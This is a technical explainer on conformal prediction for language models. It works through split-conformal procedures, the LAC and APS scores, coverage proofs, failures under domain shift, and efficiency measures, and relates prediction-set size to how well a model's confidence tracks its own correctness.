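# What the size of a language model's prediction sets shows about its self-knowledge

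## How conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's scores to build a prediction set, which contains every candidate answer the scores leave plausible. The user chooses in advance how often the sets may miss the right answer, and the method keeps to that rate on average. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed it from the late 1990s on. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, which can state falsehoods as fluently as facts.

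Conformal prediction reaches its promised coverage (the share of questions whose set contains the right answer) however poor the language model's scores are. Sets that contain the right answer to 90% of the questions therefore don't show that the model knows when it is unsure. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that even random noise can serve as the score, in which case the sets hold a random selection of answers, large enough to include the right one at the required rate. Better scores improve efficiency, which means they give smaller sets at the same coverage. Any evidence that conformal prediction offers about a model's grasp of its own reliability must therefore come from the size of the sets.

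### The procedure

Most applications use a variant called split conformal prediction. It starts from a finished model and never retrains it.

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number for how badly candidate answer y fits question x according to the model. Higher is worse.
2. Take n held-out questions with known answers, the calibration set, and compute the score of the right answer to each.
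3. Choose an error rate α, sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, compute the score of every candidate answer and keep all those at or below the threshold.

The threshold depends only on the scores of the right answers to the calibration questions. It sets how badly a right answer can score before the procedure excludes it. The "+ 1" in the rank counts the new question along with the calibration questions, which has a visible effect when there are very few of them. For n = 9 and α = 0.05, the formula gives rank 10, but there are only nine scores, so the procedure has to keep every candidate.

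In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, Zhang and Bates (2026) state that if no two scores tie, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions. For α = 0.2, that is 80% to 90% with nine calibration questions and 80% to 80.2% with 500. These figures are averages over the random draw of both the calibration questions and the new question. Coverage for a particular small calibration set can differ noticeably from the average, and coverage within one group of questions (conditional coverage) can be well below the average while coverage in another group is high enough to offset it.

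The proof of the guarantee uses the rank of the new score among the old ones and needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes this intuitively as every ordering of the examples being equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy the assumption, which is slightly weaker than independence. Calibrating on one kind of question and testing on another breaks it. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, using exam questions from 16 subjects and a coverage target of 90%. Coverage stayed close to the target when the calibration and test questions came from the same subject, but fell to about 83% when they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics.

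### Reading scores from a language model

Most of this work uses multiple-choice questions because a language model does not come with a list of candidate answers. The prompt contains the question and its lettered options and stops just before the answer. The model then assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every token that could come next. The experimenter takes the logits of the option letters and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum, to get probabilities that add up to one. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this for six letters in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*. Kumar and colleagues did it for four, using Meta's LLaMA-13B, and averaged the probabilities over ten prompts because the model's output depended heavily on the wording.

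The rescaling discards any probability the model gave to tokens other than the option letters. Each option's score is then its share of the probability given to all the options, which is different from a judgement that the option is true.

Relying on logits has further limits. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, note that not all providers release full logits, and that when a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning largely determines the logits of the final answer. One workaround, which *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) credits to Su and colleagues, is to sample many answers from the model and compute the nonconformity score from them.

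Two scores dominate the literature. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives option y on question x. The LAC score, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier", is

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) introduced this score in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, where they looked for the smallest average set size at a given coverage. Setting a threshold on the score means applying the same probability cut-off to every question.

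Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, objected to exactly that. One cut-off for easy and hard questions often gives poor conditional coverage, even when the model's probabilities are correct. Their alternative, "adaptive prediction sets" or APS, scores a candidate by the total probability of all answers at least as likely as it is:

s(x, y) = the sum of p(y′ | x) over all y′ with p(y′ | x) ≥ p(y | x).

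In APS, each option's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the options ranked above it, so the least likely option always scores 1. Many versions also randomise whether the last answer added to the set stays in it. APS sets tend to be larger than LAC sets.

### Nine calibration questions

As an example, nine calibration questions might have LAC scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85 for their right answers. A score of 0.02 means the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.98, and a score of 0.85 means it gave the right answer only 0.15. With α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8 and the eighth score is 0.60, so an option stays in the set if its probability is at least 0.40. With α = 0.1, the rank is 9 and the threshold is 0.85, so the cut-off drops to 0.15. These cut-offs give the following sets for three new questions.

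| Test question | Option probabilities | Set size at α = 0.2 | Set size at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Split | 0.45, 0.41, 0.10, 0.04 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0 | 4 |

At α = 0.2, the flat question, on which the model is least certain, gets the smallest set. Anyone who takes a small set as a sign of confidence would wrongly conclude that the model is most certain about this question. The average size of the three sets also hides the problem, because it is exactly one, the same as for a model that returned a single answer each time. Lowering α to 0.1 gives the flat question the largest set instead, even though the model and its probabilities stay the same.

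An empty set is always an error, so it counts toward the errors that α allows. The LAC score leaves the flat question's set empty because adding its best option would have only a 0.35 chance of capturing the right answer, while adding the runner-up on the split question has a 0.41 chance. With four options, the top probability is at least 0.25, so LAC sets cannot be empty once the threshold is 0.75 or higher. Empty sets occur mainly when α is large.

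An empty set can mean different things. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, working with two-label problems, treat an empty set as a sign of novelty (no label fits well enough) and a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity. But empty sets also occur when a model is more accurate than the user required. If a model is right 95% of the time and the user allows 20% errors, a procedure that meets its target closely will drop some right answers. Romano and colleagues give an example in which the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the target is only 50%. The best randomised procedure returns the top answer five times in six and nothing otherwise, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) concludes that if the allowed error rate α is 0.2 and 20% of the sets are empty, most of the other predictions are probably right. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports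 a similar result on a breast cancer dataset, where almost 19% of the sets were empty, none contained both labels, and very few of the single answers were wrong.

Sadinle and colleagues propose two ways to fix empty sets. The first is quick and fills each empty set with the answer an ordinary classifier would give. In the example, however, the flat question would then get a set of one answer, just like the near-certain question. The second lowers the cut-offs step by step until no set is empty, while keeping the sets as small as possible.

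APS behaves differently. Its threshold can't be calculated from the nine LAC scores, because that would require the full probabilities for each calibration question, but suppose it were 0.92. The near-certain, split and flat questions would then get one, two and three answers, so the less certain questions would get larger sets, as they should. At a threshold of 0.80, the near-certain question would get an empty set, because its top option already scores 0.90. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by always including one more answer, the one that brings the total up to or past the threshold, which makes the sets for all three questions larger by one at either threshold. The size of a single set is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score, the error rate and how empty sets are treated.

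### What self-knowledge means here

Self-knowledge here means how well a model's own signals track whether its answers are right, and implies nothing about awareness. The signals may be option probabilities, a stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, or a number that researchers derive from the model's internal activity.

A model's self-knowledge is different from its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put trivia questions to several models and separately asked each model whether it knew the answer. They measured how well the yes-or-no replies separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and about 2.5 is near-perfect. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly and scored 0.68, while GPT 5.2 answered 85.2% correctly and scored 0.94.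 Gemini's replies still matched its results more often than any other model's in the comparison, because it answered yes to 96% of questions and was usually right. A model that gets 90% of questions right and always answers yes will be correct about itself 90% of the time, even with no information about which of its answers are wrong.

Self-knowledge also differs from calibration of confidence, which means that answers given with confidence p are right a share p of the time. (The calibration set in conformal prediction is unrelated, despite the name.) A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. A model that reports 60% on every right answer and 55% on every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet its confidence completely separates the two. Self-knowledge as defined above is discrimination,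 the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones across different questions, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

Researchers use the terms for self-knowledge in quite different ways. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the area, finds no consensus on what metacognition in a language model would be. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses "self-knowledge" for the ability to recognise questions that have no definite answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe. A model could recognise every such question and still be unable to tell which of its answers to ordinary trivia questions are right.

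### Measuring it without sets

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early measurements, which did not involve conformal prediction. The researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters and defined two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to the option "True" when it is shown a question and its own answer. Without worked examples, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and sat near 50%. With examples they improved, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. P(IK), for "I know", is a model's estimate, before it answers, of how likely it is to answer correctly. To train this estimate, the researchers sampled 30 answers per question, marked them, and trained the model with an added output to predict the share it would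 get right. On held-out trivia, the largest model's P(IK) was higher for a question it could answer than for one it could not about 86% of the time, where chance is 50%. After training on trivia alone, the figure was 61% on a task of completing passages, and calibration on new tasks was often poor. Because P(IK) might only reflect how hard a question is for anyone, the researchers also compared two models on questions that just one of them got right. Each model gave a higher P(IK) to its own successes than to the other's, a small but real difference of about 5 to 7 percentage points.

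Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, applied the P(IK) idea to ten open-weight models and examined what the training taught them. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, predicted and actual accuracy had an average correlation of 0.73 on topics held out from training. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they mostly followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model's probabilities concentrated on one option, whether or not it was right. On medical questions, one model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and they were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong answer.

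Prediction sets also have this difficulty, since LAC and APS both use the same option probabilities. If the option with probability 0.05 were the right answer to the near-certain question in the example, the set at α = 0.2 would still contain only one answer, and it would be wrong.

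## Why coverage holds however bad the scores are

The coverage guarantee holds even when a model makes confident mistakes of this kind. The model makes them about as often on calibration questions as on test questions, and the mistakes on calibration questions raise the threshold until the sets are large enough to meet the guarantee. A short proof makes this argument precise.

### The rank argument

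Let S₁ to Sₙ be the nonconformity scores of the right answers to the n calibration questions, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the right answer to the new question. We don't know Sₙ₊₁ in advance, but we do know the chance that it takes each possible rank among the n + 1 scores.

1. Under exchangeability, no position in the list of n + 1 questions is special. The same function computes all the scores, so no position in the list of scores is special either.
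2. If no two scores tie, Sₙ₊₁ is therefore equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).
3. Write k for the threshold's rank, ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The set contains the right answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no higher than the k-th lowest calibration score, which is the same as being among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores.
4. The probability of that is k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than one to (n + 1)(1 − α), so coverage is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

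With nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, k is 8 and coverage is exactly 8/10 without ties. Ties can only raise coverage. If all candidates get the same score, they all meet the threshold, so every set contains all the options and coverage is 100%. The lower bound on coverage therefore still holds with ties, but the upper bound can fail unless ties are broken at random.

The proof of coverage works whatever the score measures. It requires the score to be a fixed function, chosen without looking at the calibration answers and applied in the same way to every question. The score could be one minus the model's probability, the number of letters in the option, or the output of a random number generator.

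*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) reaches the same result through permutation tests, which compare a dataset with reordered versions of itself. For each candidate answer, conformal prediction adds the new question and that answer to the calibration data, tests whether the enlarged dataset still looks exchangeable, and drops the answer if the test rejects. Dropping the right answer is a false alarm, and keeping a wrong one is usually a missed detection. A permutation test with a useless statistic still keeps false alarms within the chosen rate but detects very little, so a useless score leaves coverage intact but fills the sets with wrong answers.

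The argument's first premise is therefore exactly true if exchangeability holds and no scores tie. Average coverage is then k/(n + 1) for every score, so two systems with the same n and α have the same average coverage, even if one score tracks the model's reliability perfectly and the other is noise.

The scatter around that average doesn't depend on the quality of the model's scores either. Angelopoulos and Bates show that coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a Beta distribution whose shape depends only on n and α. For α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about three percentage points with 100 calibration questions and about one with 1,000, where coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. If one model covers 91% of questions and another 89%, the difference may come entirely from which calibration questions were drawn.

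### A score drawn at random

Suppose each option's score is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the model or the question. With α = 0.1 and many calibration questions, the threshold settles near 0.9. Each option then has a 90% chance of staying in the set, whether it is right or wrong, so coverage is 90%, which is the target. With K options, the average set size is K(1 − α), or 3.6 for four options.

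| Set size | Share of questions | Share of these sets that contain the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0% |

With the random score, set sizes vary from question to question purely by chance, but the variation looks much like that of a model that finds some questions harder than others. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend computing coverage separately for sets of each size, which exposes the difference. The random score does badly on this check because its two-option sets contain the correct answer only half the time.

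If the right answer is equally likely to be any of the K options, a set of m options contains it with probability m/K. The average set size for a system that ignores the question is then K times the coverage, however it picks its options. With four options and 90% coverage, that average is 3.6. If the right answer is more often C than A, a system can do slightly better by favouring C, still without reading the question. Averages are larger than 3.6 for the constant score, which returns all four options every time, and for a score that tends to rank right answers below wrong ones.

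Real models do much better. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option exam questions. With a 90% coverage target, slightly stricter variants of the procedure gave sets of about 2.0 options on average. Sets this small show that the model's option probabilities carry information about the answers, which the coverage figure alone could not have shown.

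### Coverage within subjects

The quality of a score can show in the conditional coverage of the prediction sets as well as in their efficiency. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) names both as properties that depend on the score.

Calibration controls only average coverage, so coverage can be high in one subject and low in another. In an example adapted from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of the questions are about history and 10% about chemistry. A system gives one answer to each question and is always right in history and always wrong in chemistry. Its coverage is 90% and its average set size is one. A second system that also gives one answer per question and makes the same number of errors, but spread evenly over both subjects, has the same coverage and set size. Only coverage by subject distinguishes the two systems, and it shows that the first system's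 confidence in chemistry is badly misplaced.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) had Mistral 7B write long answers about inventions and landmarks, and used one threshold to remove doubtful claims from both. Coverage, the share of answers in which every remaining claim is correct, met the target on average but was too high for inventions and too low for landmarks. They then trained a small separate network to predict from each prompt where its threshold should lie, and divided the scores by that prediction. Coverage came much closer to the target in both categories, and they saw a similar improvement on two categories of MMLU questions. The language model had not changed, so the unevenness came from the score.

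Uneven coverage is still weak evidence against the model, because even correct probabilities can produce it. If the model's probabilities are exactly right for the three test questions in the earlier example, the LAC score gives the following coverage.

| Test question | Coverage at α = 0.2 | Coverage at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 90% | 90% |
| Split | 86% | 86% |
| Flat | 0% | 100% |

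The flat question goes from never covered to always covered because the cut-off falls from 0.40 to 0.15. The model's knowledge of its own uncertainty is perfect in both columns.

Equal coverage across subjects and difficulty levels doesn't prove that a score is good either. The random score covers 90% of questions in every subject and at every level of difficulty, because it treats all questions alike. Conditional coverage is therefore a useful second sign of score quality only alongside set size. Equal coverage with small sets requires an informative score, but a random score can also produce it if the sets are large.

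### Why no method can promise coverage for every question

A stronger guarantee would ensure 90% coverage for each individual question, not just on average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can achieve this exactly from finite data without strong assumptions. For methods that attempt it, an argument by Tibshirani and colleagues leads back to the chance size of K(1 − α).

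Suppose a question is so specific that it has zero probability of appearing in the calibration data. Now suppose a second world is identical except that the right answer to this question is picked at random from the K options. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same sets. In the second world, a set of m options contains the right answer with probability m/K, so the sets must average at least K(1 − α) options to contain it with probability at least 1 − α. The method must therefore return sets just as large in the actual world, even if the answer is obvious.

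For four options and a 90% target, that means an average of at least 3.6 options on every such question. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the method does no better than one that returns all the options 90% of the time and none otherwise. The bound does not apply to questions that have a positive probability of recurring, but few prompts to a language model repeat word for word.

Coverage can be guaranteed within each of a limited number of groups by calibrating each group separately. Kumar and colleagues, for example, did this for exam subjects, which gave each subject its own threshold. Coverage within each subject then meets the target for any score, including the random one. Coverage by subject therefore provides evidence about the score only if the subjects share a threshold. With separate thresholds, the sets are larger in subjects where the model's scores are worse.

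### When coverage fails

If coverage misses its target by more than the Beta distribution allows, either the code has an error or one of the assumptions is false. The cause is usually a change between calibration and testing, or a list of candidate answers that lacks the right one.

A change of subject alone can make coverage fail, as it did when Kumar and colleagues switched from computer science to business ethics. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) also report that standard conformal prediction tends to miss its coverage target on MMLU when the calibration and test questions come from different domains, especially very different ones. They improved coverage by giving more weight to the calibration questions most similar to the test questions.

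Coverage can also fail when the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only two settings used to run the model, the numerical precision of its weights and the temperature. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so low values sharpen the probabilities. They tested eight small models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings, but 63.9% when it used other settings, with a low of 50.8%. Coverage fell most at low temperatures, probably because sharpening pushes the probability of a right answer towards zero unless the model ranks it first, and so below a cut-off set at a higher temperature. On some other combinations of model and dataset, the mismatch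 did little harm or even raised coverage above the target.

These failures are poor evidence about self-knowledge. In the temperature experiment, recalibrating under the right settings restored coverage without any change to the model. When the subject changes, the size of the drop in coverage depends on the score, but even correct probabilities can produce a drop. If every calibration question resembled the near-certain one above, the LAC cut-off at α = 0.2 would be 0.90. Every flat question would then get an empty set, so coverage on those questions would be zero even with perfect probabilities. The random score would keep its 90% coverage through any change of subject or temperature because its distribution never changes, so a system that passes these tests may have far less self-knowledge than one that fails.

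Candidates can be missing when questions are open-ended, because the experimenter builds the set from answers sampled from the model. If no sample is right, no threshold can put the right answer in the set. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the probability of this the minimum achievable risk level, and estimates it by dividing the number of calibration questions without a right sample by n + 1. If 30 of 99 calibration questions have no right sample, the estimate is 0.30, and no threshold can bring the error rate down to 0.1. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) gives a lower bound of (1 − α)p on overall coverage, where p is the probability that the candidates include the right answer. The bound assumes that the threshold works as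 intended whenever they do. Coverage also cannot exceed p, so with p = 0.7 and α = 0.1 it lies between 63% and 70%.

Coverage can fall far short of its target. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, sampled 50 answers per question from Qwen3-8B and grouped them by meaning. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, coverage was 36.7% against a target of 90%. This equaled the share of questions for which a right answer appeared among the samples (on TriviaQA, both figures were 81.1%). The SimpleQA sets held only 1.77 distinct answers on average because the model produced few distinct answers, and most of the sets contained no right one. Their small size would look impressive without the coverage figure, so set sizes are comparable only between systems that reach the same coverage.

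*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) restores the guarantee by adding an artificial candidate called "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model did not produce. The method can then meet any coverage target, but a set that includes this candidate is inefficient because it rules out almost nothing. The researchers therefore try to use the candidate as rarely as possible.

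The right answer is usually missing from a model's samples because the model lacked the knowledge or because the experimenter drew too few samples. Azizi also measured whether the model's own signals give any warning of this, using how much its answers varied when it saw the same wording of a question repeatedly. Given one question with the right answer missing from the samples and one with it present, the answers varied more on the first about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. This variation thus gave some warning of the gaps in the model's knowledge, even though coverage was far below target on many of the same datasets.

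## What a score must get right to produce the smallest sets

Coverage is the same for every score, but set size depends on the score. In *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) identified the scores that give the smallest sets in an idealised setting with unlimited calibration and test questions. Their result uses Q(y | x), the true conditional probability of answer y given question x, which is how often y would be right if x came up again and again. They proved that the average set size is as small as possible at every error rate exactly when the score orders question-answer pairs by Q(y | x), with more probable pairs always getting lower nonconformity scores. Pairs with equal probabilities can go in any order.

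The score must get this order right across questions as well as within each one. Suppose, for example, that the near-certain, split and flat questions from earlier are equally common and that their option probabilities are the true ones.

The table gives average set sizes at exactly 90% coverage. Options right on the threshold are included at random, just often enough to reach 90%.

| Score | Near-certain (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | Split (0.45, 0.41, 0.10, 0.04) | Flat (0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15) | Average |
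|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC (one minus the true probability) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.20 |
| APS, from the true probabilities | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| Rank of the option within its question | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.73 |
| Random | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.60 |

The rank score puts the four options in the correct order for every question, yet its sets are about a quarter larger than the LAC sets. It gives the same score to the third option on the near-certain question, which has a probability of 0.03, and the third option on the flat question, which has a probability of 0.20. APS starts from the true probabilities but changes their order across questions. It gives the last option on every question a score of 1, although these options have probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.15.

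The theorem requires the right order at every error rate. At a single error rate, a score only has to put the right pairs on each side of one cut-off. In the example, the cut-off for 90% coverage is 0.15, and shuffling the pairs above 0.15 among themselves would leave the average set size at 2.20 options. Set size measured at one coverage level is therefore much stronger evidence about the score near that cut-off than about the rest of the order.

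### The proof

The proof rests on a trade-off between set size and errors. Dropping answer y from the set for question x reduces the average set size by the share of questions that are x, and raises the error rate by that share times Q(y | x). Each unit of size removed therefore adds Q(y | x) to the error rate, so dropping the pairs with the lowest Q(y | x) first gives the smallest average set size for a fixed limit on the error rate.

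Vovk and colleagues make this precise with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to test one hypothesis against another. Here the null hypothesis is that a question is paired with its right answer, and the alternative is that it is paired with one of the K options picked at random.

1. Let P(x, y) be the probability that the procedure drops y from the set for x, and let q(x) be the share of questions that are x.
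2. Dropping a right answer is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is the sum of q(x) Q(y | x) P(x, y) over all pairs, and it has to equal α.
3. Keeping a randomly picked answer is a missed detection. The missed-detection rate is one minus the sum of q(x) (1/K) P(x, y), and the average set size is K times this rate.
4. By the lemma, the test with the fewest missed detections at a given false-alarm rate rejects the pairs for which the null probability is smallest relative to the alternative probability. That ratio is K × Q(y | x), so the test drops pairs in order of Q(y | x), lowest first.
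5. A score that gets two unequal pairs in the wrong order, or ties them, does worse than this at some error rate.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) proves the lemma in terms of prediction sets. Suppose the best procedure keeps every answer with a true probability of at least t, and a second procedure has at least the same coverage. Compared with the best procedure, the second adds only answers with probabilities below t and removes only answers with probabilities of at least t. It therefore has to add at least as many answers as it removes to make up the lost coverage, so its sets can't be smaller on average.

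The theorem relies on random tie-breaking to meet the error rate exactly. Without it, finding the smallest sets means choosing the combination of pairs that best fills the error allowance. Vovk and colleagues note that such packing problems may have no explicit solution.

Tibshirani and colleagues drop the assumption of unlimited data. For any fixed number of calibration questions, they compare all methods, conformal or not, that guarantee coverage for all exchangeable data. Conformal prediction with the score 1/Q(y | x) and random tie-breaking produces the smallest average sets, provided every answer has some chance of being right. They note that Hoff (2023) and Koning and van Meer (2025) proved versions of this result.

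When coverage is guaranteed separately for each answer category, such as each diagnosis in a medical test, Sadinle and colleagues apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma once per category. The score then only has to order questions correctly for each category, and the order doesn't have to hold between categories.

### The likeness to proper scoring rules

Vovk and colleagues compare their result to proper scoring rules, which score probability forecasts so that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities. A rule that rewarded exaggerated confidence would be improper. Two proper rules are log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and Brier loss, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome.

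Vovk and colleagues call a measure of efficiency "probabilistic" if the true conditional probabilities are always an optimal score for it. Four of the ten measures they examine are probabilistic, including average set size and the average number of wrong answers in a set. At exact coverage, these two differ by a constant, because the average number of right answers in a set equals the coverage.

The other two measures do not depend on an error rate. They use the p-value of each option, which is the error rate at which the option drops out of the set. The third measure adds up the p-values of all the options, which gives the set size averaged over every error rate from 0 to 1. The fourth does the same for wrong answers only. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau and Zargarbashi (2026) tested several summaries that combine error rates in this way. They used them for selective prediction, where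 a system answers only the questions it is most confident about, and for detecting changes in the data. The summaries often recovered information about the ranking of inputs that set size at a single error rate had lost.

Unlike log loss, set size depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to check the probabilities themselves. Set sizes are also comparable only at equal coverage. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) raises the same comparison problem for the number of wrong answers, which it reports only because it found no proper scoring rule for prediction sets in classification.

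Efficient sets can still yield good probabilities. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2018), in *From conformal to probabilistic prediction*, reasoned that if a conformal predictor is close to optimal, its p-values have the same order as the true probabilities and only need rescaling. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, using a score based on the distances to the nearest images with the same label and with different labels. The rescaled p-values had an average log loss of 0.050, against 0.064 for a standard method with its best settings.

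### Counting single answers

Researchers have often judged conformal predictors by another measure, the share of sets that contain more than one answer. True probabilities are not always the best score by this measure. Vovk and colleagues give an example with an error rate of 0.2 and one question, whose three answers have true probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Ordering the three answers by true probability drops the least likely one every time, which uses the whole error allowance and leaves two answers in every set. A different score ranks the top answer first and ties the other two. It drops both of them 40% of the time and keeps all three answers otherwise. Dropping both excludes the correct answer half the time, so the error rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

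| Score | Sets returned | Coverage | Average size | More than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | The top two, always | 80% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Top answer against the rest | The top one 40% of the time, all three 60% | 80% | 2.2 | 60% |

Vovk and colleagues call the second score "signed predictability" and prove that it is optimal for this measure in general. Let f(x) be the probability that the most likely answer to question x is right. The score gives the top answer a conformity of f(x) and every other answer −f(x), where higher is better. Reducing a set to its top answer causes an error with probability 1 − f(x), so the procedure does this first for the questions whose top answer is most likely to be right. If every set has been reduced to one answer and some of the error allowance remains, the procedure empties sets, starting with the questions whose top answer is least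 likely to be right.

For the near-certain, split and flat questions at 90% coverage, this score returns more than one answer about 55% of the time, compared with 67% for LAC. But its sets are larger on average, with 2.64 answers compared with 2.20. Neither score is better on both measures, even though both use the true probabilities.

The share of single answers is arguably a closer measure of self-knowledge than average set size. To maximise this share, a score has to rank questions by the chance that the top answer is right, which is discrimination as defined earlier. Average size also rewards a model for ruling out some of the wrong options on a question it can't answer. Narrowing four options to two shows useful knowledge of the subject, but it may reveal little about whether the model's best guess is right.

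The share still depends on accuracy. A model that is right on 95% of questions can give a single answer to every question at an error rate of 5%, even if it cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Vovk and colleagues also see a disadvantage in a measure that encourages a predictor to ignore differences among the less likely answers, even though these differences may be large. They avoid calling such measures "improper" because some may turn out to be useful.

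Under other measures, the best procedure can be stranger. If the aim is to minimise the number of sets containing any wrong answer, the best procedure for the same three-answer question returns all three answers 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. Another measure counts only the answers beyond the first in each set. Vovk and colleagues test it on two questions whose answers all have probabilities very close to one third, with an error rate of two thirds. Ordering by true probability gives one question two answers and the other none, because of tiny differences in probability. Giving each question one answer scores better on this measure, although the average size is one either way.

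The choice of measure also mattered on real data. Vovk and colleagues compared several scores on 2,007 images of handwritten digits. Scores that estimated the true probabilities did better on the p-values of wrong answers, while those that estimated signed predictability did better on a measure related to the share of single answers. This held except when the estimates came from very few neighbouring images. A third type of score, based on ratios of distances, did best on both measures.

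*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops a score to reduce both the average set size and the share of sets with more than one answer. The score often reduced that share substantially, for example by 20%, while slightly increasing the average size.

### Set size as a measure of information

Zhang and Bates connect set size to information theory by putting size and errors into a single loss. For a prediction set Γ and a right answer y, the loss is

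|Γ| + (1/λ) × (1 if y is not in Γ, otherwise 0).

The loss is one unit for each answer in the set, plus 1/λ units if the set leaves out the correct answer, where λ is between 0 and 1. Including an answer with true probability p adds one unit to the loss and reduces the expected penalty for a miss by p/λ, so the answer is worth including when p is at least λ. The best set therefore contains exactly the answers whose true probability is at least λ.

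A LAC set has the same form, but it uses the model's probabilities and takes the cut-off from the calibration questions. In the earlier example with nine calibration questions, lowering α moved the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.15, which raised the implied penalty for a miss from 2.5 extra answers to about 6.7. Comparisons using this loss, unlike those using set size alone, don't require equal coverage, because the loss penalizes misses directly.

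If the model's probabilities are wrong, its sets may have a higher loss than the best ones. Zhang and Bates call the average excess loss the conformal information divergence, written D. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the true probabilities are those of the split question, so the best set contains the top two answers. Its expected loss is 2 + 0.14/0.2 = 2.7. A model that gives the four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 keeps only the first, for an expected loss of 1 + 0.55/0.2 = 3.75, so its divergence on this question is 1.05. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.02, which are also wrong, it would keep the right two answers and have a divergence of zero, because an error adds to the divergence only if it moves an answer across the cut-off.

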